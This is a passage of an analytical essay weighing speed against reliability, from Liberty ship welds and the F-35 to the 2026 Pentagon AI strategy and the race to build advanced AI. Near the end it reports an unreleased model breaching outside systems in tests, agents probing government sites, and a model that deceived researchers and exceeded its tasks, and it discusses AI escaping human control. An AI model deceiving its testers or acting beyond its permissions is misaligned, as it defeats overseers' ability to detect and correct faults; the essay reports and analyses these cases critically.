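The government had weighed speed against the risks it knew about, so that bargain did not cover faked welds, even though they also helped to finish ships sooner. In the earlier example, a ministry gained by taking a ship three months early at an added risk of 5 per cent. If faked welds secretly raise that risk to 15 per cent, the ministry will still take the ship, but on average it will lose by doing so. If a welder had admitted that a joint was weak, an inspector could have ordered a repair or knowingly let the ship sail. Fraud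 took that choice away from the government and gave the crew no chance to object.

Officials were still partly responsible. Some welders will cheat if yards pay them for speed and nobody supports the inspectors. Officials should have allowed for some cheating when they estimated the risk, just as a shopkeeper allows for theft without permitting it.

### Lives, claims and consent

Utilitarians judge a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill attributed to Jeremy Bentham the maxim that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. On this view, the Maritime Commission was right to hurry if the extra cargo saved more people than the fractures killed, whoever they were.

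John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone may sensibly accept pain now for his own later benefit, but a soldier's survival does nothing for a seaman who has drowned. Utilitarians can reply that the soldiers who would die without supplies are distinct persons too, and that ignoring the numbers means letting more people die.

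T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compared people's complaints one at a time. He held that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. On his view, small benefits to many people cannot together outweigh a grave harm to one. This would protect a seaman whose life was put at risk merely to make goods slightly cheaper. It would protect him less if the risk was taken to supply soldiers with ammunition they needed, because they may die too.

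A seaman's complaint also depends on whether we judge it before the voyage, when fractures add only slightly to his chance of dying, or afterwards, when he may be dead. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argued for judging policies that impose risk by each person's prospects beforehand. On that test, a seaman might accept a small added risk as part of a policy that also made his country safer.

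Critics can answer that an average across all seamen hides the worst cases, such as a crew sent to Alaska in January in an unmodified ship. Even a tiny risk is hard to justify to the person facing it if removing it would have cost almost nothing. Seamen therefore had a stronger complaint about square hatch corners and lax inspection than about the decision to weld the ships.

Seamen signed on for pay, and their consent might answer some of these objections, but only for risks they knew about and could refuse. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume ridiculed the idea that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship if he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean. Hume was writing about citizens and their governments, but his example applies almost literally to a crew that finds a crack in its ship in mid-Atlantic. Seamen who signed on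 in 1944, after a year of newspaper reports, had consented to more than those who signed on in 1942.

Conscripts do not consent. Rawls thought conscription was justified only in defence of liberty, and wanted the risks to be shared as evenly as possible. Unreliable equipment can make the risks uneven even when the draft is fair, because one conscript may be assigned to a proven tank while another, drafted the same day, is assigned to one that catches fire on the march.

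Because soldiers cannot refuse, they depend on their superiors to protect them from needless danger. Michael Walzer, in *Two Kinds of Military Responsibility* (1981), argued that officers answer to the soldiers below them as well as to the commanders above, and must not waste the soldiers' lives. However, protecting one group may endanger another. If an army holds back an unreliable tank to spare its crew, the infantry may have to attack without it. The army owes the infantry the same care, so its duty to its soldiers can sometimes be a reason to use imperfect equipment early.

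### Equipment decisions in court

British judges have had to decide how far the law should enforce such a duty. In March 2003 a British tank near Basra, in Iraq, fired on another by mistake and killed two soldiers. In 2005 and 2006 roadside bombs killed soldiers on patrol in Snatch Land Rovers, whose light armour gave little or no protection against them. Survivors and relatives sued the Ministry of Defence. They argued that the tanks should have had devices to identify friendly vehicles and show crews where they were aiming, and that the patrols should have had better vehicles or equipment.

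The ministry relied mainly on combat immunity, a rule that bars negligence claims over what armed forces do while fighting. The rule developed from a case early in the Second World War, when an Australian warship collided with a merchant ship, the *Coptic*. Justice Dixon of the High Court of Australia held that forces owed no duty of care during active operations against the enemy, but could owe one during other wartime activities, such as manoeuvring in a harbour. The Australian government eventually lost the case.

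In *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court decided by four to three that the claims could go to trial. Lord Hope, for the majority, reasoned that people training soldiers or fitting equipment to tanks have "time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment", so combat immunity did not cover the tank claims. The court left the question open for one of the Land Rover claims, because local commanders might have made some of the decisions during operations. It did not rule that the ministry had been negligent.

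The majority did not open every equipment decision to challenge, either. The families in the Land Rover cases also relied on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Lord Hope thought this right would seldom apply to high-level procurement decisions closely tied to politics, or to decisions made in contact with the enemy. Judges would have to examine the facts of the cases in between. If a court applied the same reasoning to the Liberty ships, it would probably leave the choice between welding and riveting to the government, but might examine why a yard's inspectors had let bad welds through.

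Lord Mance, dissenting, doubted that courts could judge equipment separately from combat. To decide whether missing devices had caused the tank deaths, a judge would also have to examine the conduct of officers on the ground, one of whom had allegedly failed to pass on the position of the other tanks. He feared that soldiers might ask a court during a war to ban equipment they considered inadequate. *The judicialisation of war* (Scorer, 2013) reports that other critics raised the same possibility. The majority answered that judges must allow for the pressures of war and avoid imposing unrealistic duties.

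Even Lord Mance would have allowed a claim over a defect that could just as well have caused an accident on Salisbury Plain, an army training area in England. A defect that makes a hull break in still water at its builder's dock is of that kind.

The *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021* has since set a six-year limit on negligence claims over deaths or injuries on operations abroad. The period can start later, when claimants first learn that negligence was to blame, which matters if a defect has been hidden. Human rights claims must begin within six years of the incident or one year of the claimant's learning of it, whichever is later. The Land Rover families sued within about three years, so the new limit would not have stopped them.

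In April 2026 the High Court decided a large case about hearing loss in the armed forces. It did not have to rule on how far combat immunity extends because the two sides had resolved that issue by agreement in 2024, according to Pickering's *New guidelines adopted in military deafness claim*.

Part of the complaint about the Land Rovers was that better vehicles had come too late. When the government settled one family's claim in 2017, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2017) included an apology for the delay in introducing protected vehicles "which could have saved lives". According to the BBC's *Mother wins MoD apology over 'Snatch' Land Rover death*, 37 service personnel had died in Snatch Land Rovers in Iraq and Afghanistan.

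## Does the wartime reasoning hold for peacetime weapons and military AI?

The best-known wartime cases are a poor sample for judging haste in general. People remember the Liberty ships because a few broke in two and the proximity fuze because it worked so well, but the histories leave out many rushed weapons with less dramatic results. Since 1945 the United States has often started producing weapons in peacetime before testing was finished, a practice called concurrency, and several researchers have measured how those programmes turned out.

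### Did overlapping programmes do worse?

Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, examined 14 weapons that the Pentagon developed in the 1970s and later deployed. Glass looked at initial operational testing, in which troops try out early production models under realistic conditions, and asked how much of it planners had left until after the decision to start production. If testing runs from t₁ to t₂ and the production decision comes at time P, then

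concurrency = 100 × (t₂ − P) / (t₂ − t₁).

A programme that planned to finish testing first scores 0, and one that left all its testing until afterwards scores 100.

| Concurrency | Programmes | Average unit cost, as % of plan | Average delay, as % of planned length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High (66 or more) | 4 | 288 | 50 |
| Medium (33 to 66) | 5 | 233 | 71 |
| Low (under 33) | 5 | 193 | 59 |

More concurrent programmes tended to overrun their budgets by more, but the link was weak. Concurrency accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. In a sample of 14 programmes, chance alone would produce a correlation with cost growth that strong almost one time in five. Much else affected cost. The Copperhead artillery shell and the CH-47 helicopter had the same concurrency score of 67, but the shell ended up at more than five times its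 planned unit cost and the helicopter at 1.4 times.

Later researchers did not find a stronger link. In *Design Build Concurrency* (2009), a study for the US Navy, Birchler, Groo and Christle measured overlap by the share of development funds that fell in the same years as production funds, rather than by testing. They found that this share did not predict cost growth in 28 programmes. The one pattern they noticed was lower cost growth in programmes with more planned overlap. With one extreme case excluded, production costs grew by about 110 per cent on average where planned overlap was under 30 per cent, and by about 50 per cent where it was higher. But they chose the 30 per cent line after looking at the data, which makes it easier to find a gap by chance.

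Drezner, Jarvaise and colleagues (1993) used a much larger database of 197 programmes in their RAND study, *An Analysis of Weapon System Cost Growth*. In the 128 that were at least three years into full development, costs had grown by about 20 per cent on average. They found no strong relationship between overlap and cost growth, though they warned that some of the recorded test dates were unreliable. Longer programmes tended to have more cost growth, which favours overlap if it really shortens them.

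These studies don't show that concurrency is harmless, because they leave out the worst failures. Glass studied only weapons that reached the troops, which excluded the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun. DIVAD went into production well before testing was complete, and the programme ended in 1985 after the Army had bought 146 guns that performed poorly. Birchler and colleagues also left out cancelled programmes, and acknowledged that this would hide the harm if concurrency had contributed to the cancellations.

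We also learn very little from the studies about how much time concurrency saves, because they measure each programme's delay against its own plan. Suppose an overlapping programme is due in six years and takes nine, while a sequential one is due in ten and takes 15. Both are 50 per cent late, but the first delivers six years sooner. Drezner and Smith (1990), in *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, found no strong association between the length of a plan and how well the programme kept to it, so an ambitious schedule is not bound to fail. Glass suggested that the Pentagon should also draw up a plan with as little overlap as possible for its most important concurrent programmes. Congress could then see how many months the overlap was supposed to save, a figure needed for any defence of early fielding.

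How much engineers know when they commit themselves seems to matter more than overlap itself. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020), unit costs grew by 5.5 per cent in programmes that had released at least 90 per cent of their design drawings by the critical design review, the main check on a detailed design. They grew by 45.1 per cent in the others. Schedules grew by 10.3 per cent in the first group and 50.3 per cent in the second. Programmes that had tested a complete prototype by the same point had schedule growth of 13 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the rest. These are small samples, and GAO had only 17 programmes for a similar analysis in 2019. An easy design is also quicker to draw and less likely to go wrong, so finishing the drawings early can't explain the whole difference. But the pattern fits the B-29, whose airframe needed few changes while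 its neglected engine caught fire.

The case for haste also depends on the strategic situation. In May 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Conahan told a Senate committee on behalf of GAO that the changed security environment gave the United States time to find out whether weapons worked before buying them in quantity (*Weapon Systems*, 1990). The Air Force had been planning to have 31 B-2 bombers on order, and more than $48 billion appropriated, before anyone knew whether the aircraft would do its job. Under the decision rule, a month of delay now did less harm, but a failed bomber was still as great a loss. Conahan thought software was the greatest risk in such programmes.

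### The F-35

The F-35 fighter had one of the largest overlaps of production and testing of any military programme, as Drew reported for the aviation news site FlightGlobal in 2015. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered 140 aircraft, with about 40 per cent of flight testing still to do.

The Pentagon must tell Congress each year what it expects to pay to retrofit these early aircraft. Its estimate was $2.57 billion in September 2012 and $1.69 billion in March 2015, of which $1.19 billion was for known faults and the rest for faults it expected to find. The figure rose to $1.76 billion a year later, according to Inside Defense. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Estimates F-35 Concurrency Costs Total $1.41B* reports a later estimate for the first 12 production lots. These sums are smaller than the F-35's reputation suggests. *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, by POGO, a watchdog group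 critical of the programme, puts spending on the F-35s bought between 2007 and 2014 at $39.4 billion. The 2015 retrofit estimate is about 4 per cent of that.

But retrofits are only part of the cost of defects. The 108 early Air Force F-35s that POGO calls "orphans" might never reach full combat standard. Leaving them without upgrades would lower the retrofit bill and make concurrency look cheaper. The 2015 estimate also left out foreign customers' aircraft and the part of the bill that Lockheed had agreed to pay.

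The promised date for ending the problem kept slipping. In 2015 the F-35 programme's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, expected to be "out of this rut" by about 2017 or 2018. In 2022 GAO calculated that the Pentagon was on course to buy about a third of all its planned F-35s before formally approving full-rate production, which it eventually did in March 2024. That spring, the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) told Congress that concurrency was the "most critical challenge" for Block 4, a large package of upgrades. By September 2025 Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025).

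Block 4 depends on new computer hardware and software called TR-3. Defense One (2025) reported that the software was so late that the Pentagon refused new F-35s for a year, then began accepting them in July 2024 with an unfinished version. At first pilots could use these aircraft only for basic training flights. In June 2026 they still could not fly them in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Air Force officials blamed part of the 2025 decline on the unfinished aircraft. Corrosion and a shortage of spare parts also contributed, and neither has much to do with starting production early.

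Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the early start of F-35 production "acquisition malpractice", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Concurrency Was Acquisition Malpractice*. Officials had believed their design tools and simulations were so good that flight tests would turn up few surprises. They were assuming that Δp, the added chance of failure, was small, and they could have checked this by flying the aircraft for longer before ordering so many.

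Defenders of the F-35 say critics keep bringing up old problems. Bogdan told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the worst overruns came before 2010, when the Pentagon reset the programme's budget and schedule, and that trends had been good since. Kendall himself later called the F-35 an "incredibly good weapon system", in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sing We Now of the F-35*. Lockheed's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, pointed to Israel's attack on Iranian air defences in October 2024, in which F-35s played a large part and Israel suffered no losses, according to Defense Daily's *Israel's Success With F-35s Against Iran's Air Defenses Makes Case For Fighter*. Taiclet had a commercial interest in praising the aircraft, but there is little doubt that it can fight.

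Their argument defends the aircraft, but the dispute is about when to start building it in quantity. The attack on Iran took place 17 years after the first production orders, so a programme that had spent two or three more years testing before it expanded could still have had F-35s ready for it. To justify the early orders, there would have to be a use for combat aircraft in those first years that the unfinished F-35 could meet and older fighters could not. Training pilots and mechanics is a real benefit, but it would have taken far fewer aircraft.

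### "As if we were at war"

The F-35's planners claimed that the risk of defects was small. Secretary Pete Hegseth, by contrast, conceded the risk in the military AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the renamed Department of Defense, issued on 9 January 2026. He wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, but Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant unreliability in general.

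The memorandum was one of three issued that day on AI, data and innovation, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth ordered seven projects, each to hold its first demonstration within six months. They range from AI agents for office work to agents that help commanders with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Officials must arrange for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet this deadline becomes a main criterion for future purchases.

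Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with security approvals, contracting rules and restrictions on sharing data. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in statute. Officials are to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

The American Bureau of Shipping's 1942 letter also ranked speed above quality and gave no figures, but in its case anyone who doubted the urgency could look up how many ships the enemy had sunk that month. Telling people to reason as if they were at war makes them assume that delay does more harm, whatever harm it really does.

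Hegseth set many deadlines for the department but named no outside event that it has to be ready for. He described a race that will last "for the foreseeable future". The argument can hold without a date, since Britain began its radar network without one, but Britain had good evidence that it was in danger. A comparable case for military AI would need evidence that a rival's forces can already use it in ways American forces could not counter, or are likely to within a year or two. The unclassified memorandum doesn't provide that evidence, although its classified annex might.

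### What a failure would cost

The answer differs so much between uses that no single ranking of the two risks can be right for all of them. The 30-day rule is one example. If two more months of checks would make a model safer, waiting would mean losing only what the new model adds to the one already in use, which is much less than losing AI altogether.

Suppose the old model saves an office worker an hour a day and the new one saves 66 minutes. Waiting 40 working days for the checks would lose each worker four hours. If a typical mistake in office work takes ten hours to fix, switching now breaks even if the new model causes two extra mistakes for every five workers over that time. Few new models are likely to be that much worse than the old one, so the department should probably switch without waiting.

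If a planning staff uses the same model and a serious mistake wastes 2,000 hours of work, the break-even rate is one extra mistake for every 500 users, with the same four hours at stake for each user. If the mistake sends a convoy to a port that cannot unload it, the loss is far greater and the acceptable rate far lower. When a model helps to choose targets, a failure may kill civilians or friendly troops, and staff hours are no longer a sensible measure of the loss. A new model might also prevent such deaths, for example by recognising an ambulance that the old one would have missed. That would be a good reason to adopt it quickly, but only testing can show which model makes fewer mistakes.

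Office work also carries a hidden danger because many people may rely on the same model. The department wants to give leading models to its three million civilian and military personnel. If a model regularly misreads a certain kind of supply table, it will do so in every depot that uses it. This would be a shared flaw, like the square hatch corners on the Liberty ships, so the danger can't be judged from the average harm of a single mistake.

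Software is much easier to test than ships. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in 500 tasks, engineers need about 1,500 independent trials without a failure. A computer can run that many in an afternoon. People still have to write realistic tasks, mark the answers and repeat the test for each new model, but they can write most of the tasks before the model comes out. For office and planning uses, the test would usually fit within a 30-day target, so engineers wouldn't need to skip it to meet the target.

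### Would anyone notice?

In office work, people will catch some mistakes because they know the subject and read the draft. They are less likely to catch an invented figure in a fluent summary of a report that none of them has read.

An AI model's mistakes are harder to see in planning than in weapons. Most military plans are never carried out, and when one goes badly there are usually several other explanations. A staff officer who followed a model's bad advice may get the blame, as submarine captains did for faulty torpedoes. When a weapon is used, the explosion is visible, but observers can't always tell whether the target was what the model classified it as.

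The measures Hegseth asked for will reveal little of this. Officials are to track how fast systems reach users, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions, and future funding will mainly depend on the last two. Heavy use shows that people like a tool or that their superiors expect them to use it, but not how often the tool is wrong. The programme needs to count errors by checking a random sample of the work, including work that nobody has complained about.

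Once someone finds a fault, software is much easier to correct than a welded hull, because engineers can withdraw a model or restore the previous one in hours. Hegseth also told programme managers to insist on systems whose parts other companies can replace, which should make it easier to change a bad model. In most cases, being able to correct faults quickly is a good argument for fielding early, but it depends on someone noticing the fault, and a later fix can't undo an attack.

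### The case for moving fast

The department's strongest argument is that it will learn more by using AI than by studying it. Hegseth wants to give operators new tools, gather feedback "within days not years" and update the tools faster than an enemy can adapt. The history of the Mark 14 torpedo partly supports this. The Navy kept the torpedo's magnetic exploder secret from the fleet until 1941, so crews had no chance to discover its faults in peacetime. Commercial models also reach the department after their developers have tested them and the public has begun using them.

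Armed forces need practice as well as equipment. Hegseth warned that exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed. This is heavy-handed, but exercises are the right place to find out how a model performs under pressure. An army that first tried AI planning tools after a war began would be like the Panther crews at Kursk. If rivals are already practising, each month of delay adds a month to their lead in experience.

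GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, putting the argument more simply: "Speed defines victory in the AI era". This is too strong as a general claim, since rushing the Panther tank into service brought little benefit.

Critics can accept the whole argument for learning from use and still object to treating tests as an obstacle. Learning from use requires someone to record what happened and compare it with what should have happened, which is most of what a testing office does. The radar engineers wanted fewer procedures but more trials, whereas Hegseth listed both as obstacles.

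They can also point to the results of haste elsewhere in the department. In its 2025 review, GAO found that even weapons on the Pentagon's fast track were delayed, and recommended that new programmes adopt better development practices from the start.

Hegseth also directed the department to use models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, and to write "any lawful use" into its contracts. A government has a fair claim to decide how it fights, but some suppliers may restrict a use because they know their model is unreliable at it. If the contract removes the restriction, the department needs its own way to find out which uses the model is unreliable at.

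### Drones that mostly fail

Ukraine provides the best recent evidence that unreliable weapons can be worth having. Its forces use huge numbers of small explosive drones, which a pilot steers through a video link. In early 2025 RUSI, the British defence institute, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of these drones failed to reach their targets. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Yet RUSI also estimated that tactical drones of all kinds accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

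The arithmetic is much like that of the proximity fuze. Suppose a drone costs $500, one in five reaches its target and one hit in four destroys the vehicle. The army uses an average of 20 drones, worth $10,000, for each vehicle destroyed. An armoured vehicle can easily cost a hundred times as much, so Ukraine could tolerate an even higher failure rate if money were the only limit. Trained pilots and time are tighter limits, since infantry under attack may not be able to wait for that many attempts.

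Ukraine's drones meet nearly all the conditions for early fielding. The country is at war and needs weapons at once. When a drone fails, usually little is lost besides the drone itself, since the pilot is some distance away. The video shows the crew how most flights ended, or at least when the signal went dead, and workshops can alter the next batch within weeks. The drones do share a flaw, because a jammer that blocks one radio frequency can stop every drone that uses it. Both sides have responded by changing frequencies and by guiding some drones through a long optical fibre, which a jammer cannot affect.

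The Ukrainian evidence is therefore a good reason to buy cheap drones quickly and accept that many will crash, but it is much less useful for judging software that chooses targets. Like the proximity fuze, an armed drone with AI guidance needs two standards. It needs a loose one for missing the enemy and a very strict one for attacking the wrong people. The phrase "imperfect alignment" covers both kinds of failure, and Hegseth gave no sign of wanting different limits for them.

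### Since January 2026

The department had begun with one of the less dangerous uses. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models across the department and became one of Hegseth's seven projects. The armed services have adopted the memorandum's language. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink told every leader to "dismantle barriers" and wrote that carrying out the strategy was "not optional". An officer who wants another month of tests will have to argue against these instructions.

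Congress has pushed partly in the other direction. The House and Senate committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill would have required the department to adopt commercial AI, but also to develop rules for governing it and set up teams to assess and oversee models, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the National Defense University. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements that Congress puts into statute. For instance, the law that Glass described in 1988 stops a major weapon from going beyond low-rate production until it has finished its initial operational testing. That law probably doesn't cover a commercial model that the department buys as a service.

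In May 2025, before the memorandum, Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon's independent operational testing office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous number. Its reports had shown how often major weapons fell short of their reliability thresholds. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated the services' own work. The services do run their own tests, but they also want their programmes to survive, much as the Bureau of Ordnance wanted to believe in its torpedo. The department will need more people who can check the results independently, because a new model is due every few months.

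## Does the wartime case support racing to build more capable AI?

The January 2026 memorandum concerned the use of AI in the armed forces, but the race argument also applies to building AI. On this view, the United States or its leading companies must develop more capable AI quickly, despite its flaws, because otherwise a rival will get ahead. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House compared the contest to the space race and called it imperative that America and its allies win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that whoever first built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would gain a decisive military and economic advantage. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written at length about the dangers, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he still thought a halt unrealistic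 because authoritarian countries would carry on.

For this to justify building flawed AI quickly, as the shipping shortage justified welding Liberty ships, five things have to be true:

- A rival will gain a large and lasting advantage if we wait.
- A flawed system is still useful.
- Its failures will be limited, and someone will notice them.
- Engineers can fix the faults in service.
- Our speed does not make the rival faster.

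Flawed AI is almost certainly useful, since models with well-known faults already write software and find security holes. The other claims are harder to defend, and some evidence for one of them counts against another.

### How much is a lead worth?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A shortage of chips may widen it. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

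American labs have been ahead for three years, but their lead has not been decisive. Chinese labs have matched each generation of American models some months later. In a cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI predicted that the most advanced hacking abilities would not stay with a few American labs for long, because "techniques spread, competitors adapt, research gaps narrow".

Aschenbrenner answers that a small lead could become a large one once AI takes over AI research, with each model helping to build a better one sooner. A lab that reached this point seven months early might gain years' worth of ordinary progress. This could happen, but it would leave people very little time to notice and correct a fault. OpenAI notes in a policy statement that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the prospect calls for "extreme caution".

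If AI improves slowly enough for engineers to correct its faults as they appear, a country that falls a few months behind can probably catch up. The argument for racing therefore relies on fast progress to make a lead decisive and on slow progress to keep the failures manageable. Its defenders can reply that a war might break out during those few months, when even a temporary lead would matter. That would be a good reason to hurry if there were evidence that a war was close.

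### The case for speed

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead gives a lab time to work on safety. A lab two years ahead can stop for six months to investigate a fault, but one only two weeks ahead probably won't. So even someone who wants a long pause later may want to move fast now, provided the leader uses its lead for safety.

If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it means that more people die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If better AI could prevent even 1 per cent of those deaths, each month's delay would lead to about 50,000 more deaths. But the benefit might take years to arrive. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials.

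The economic gains could be large too. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth until 2040. In an economy of about $30 trillion, one year of that extra growth would raise annual output by between $180 billion and $1.1 trillion.

Defenders also need AI to find security flaws before attackers do. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and several organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites,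 according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

Without those audits, attackers might have found the flaws first. But faster development also gives attackers better tools, unless defenders get each new model first. The PHP case is therefore better evidence for giving trusted defenders early access, which OpenAI supports in its action plan, than for building the next model sooner. If a lab delays a model by a month, defenders still have the previous one, so they are worse off only if attackers get something better in the meantime.

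That could happen, because one lab's restraint does not stop the others. OpenAI expects that criminals may be able to misuse any leading company's models for cyberattacks. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a lab that holds its own back gives up all the benefits of release and prevents little harm. The decision rule counts only the risk that early release adds, which is small in this case. This is a strong argument against one lab pausing alone, but it does not apply to a pause that its rivals join.

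### Does our speed make the rival faster?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race in which precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

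A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster is

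1 − μ / (en),

as long as μ is less than en. With two teams and μ = e = 1, this gives 50 per cent. With five teams it gives 80 per cent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, the risk falls to zero.

If two fully hostile teams know their own and each other's capability, the risk of disaster rises to 67 per cent. The leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, choosing a safety level of Δ/e when it is ahead by Δ, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.25 over a fully hostile rival therefore gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

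This partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a bigger lead increases safety. But halving the enmity increases safety exactly as much as doubling the lead, and a country that announces it must dominate its rivals is unlikely to make them less hostile.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which was not true in the shipyards, and that the race ends for good when the first team finishes. If several labs can reach the same point a few months apart, a lab loses much less by coming second and has less reason to cut corners.

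Some evidence suggests that AI developers respond to each other. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff in September 2026 about a voluntary pause that rival labs would join, though agreement might be hard to reach. American progress also directly helps Chinese labs, which can train their models on the output of American ones (a technique called distillation). A better American model can therefore help Chinese labs progress faster.

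Each side loses much less from a joint pause than from pausing alone. If both stop for a month, the lead stays the same and they lose only a month of benefits. But each side has to be able to check that the other has stopped. OpenAI has decided to publish figures over time on how well its models predict text, as a common measure of progress, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing such figures could make a close race between hostile teams more dangerous. Publishing them makes sense if the labs use them to keep to an agreement.

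### Can people catch and correct the failures?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say that turning AI methods into products is slower than improving the methods, and that fitting the products into organisations is slower still. They think adoption is slowest in safety-critical work, where people want evidence before they adopt a tool. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They think institutions learn from such mistakes before the technology has spread far enough for a mistake to be catastrophic.

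If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people can correct most failures, but winning the race matters less. A country that builds a better model seven months early gains little if its hospitals, factories and armies need ten years to adopt it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic system, but its doctors can ask a chatbot today. Competition can also lead institutions to speed up adoption deliberately. The Pentagon, where mistakes can kill, is trying to do this with its 30-day target for adopting new models.

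Narayanan and Kapoor answer that competition often rewards safety, as it has in the self-driving car industry, where companies with poor safety records have fallen behind. Competition has this effect when a company pays for its own accidents. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that bear only part of the harm adopt a dangerous technology too early.

Slow adoption also does not protect against failures that happen before anyone has adopted the system. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents searching US government websites that summer also did things the company had not expected. Neither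 incident was a catastrophe, and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, so both also fit the view that people can learn from failures.

The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI planned to release in October 2026, are more worrying. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. A model that deceives its testers can make a fault look fixed, whereas a brittle steel plate breaks the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. OpenAI caught the deception in this case, which is good evidence that tests can work but little evidence of how much they miss.

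Whether engineers can fix a fault in service depends on who holds the model. A company can withdraw a model only while it runs on the company's own computers. If the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or someone steals them, nobody can recall the copies.

### When the loss has no limit

When the Allies lost a Liberty ship, the loss was limited to the vessel, its cargo and sometimes its crew. Some researchers think that an AI that escapes human control could kill everyone. If there is even a small chance of that, the wartime case for accepting unreliable equipment does not carry over to AI.

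Suppose launching a powerful AI system a year early would save 6 million people, about a tenth of the people who die each year. The break-even failure rate is then 6 million divided by the number of people a failure would kill.

| What a failure would do | People lost | Break-even added risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kill 1 million people | 1 million | Over 100% |
| Kill 100 million people | 100 million | 6% |
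| Kill everyone alive | 8 billion | 0.075% |
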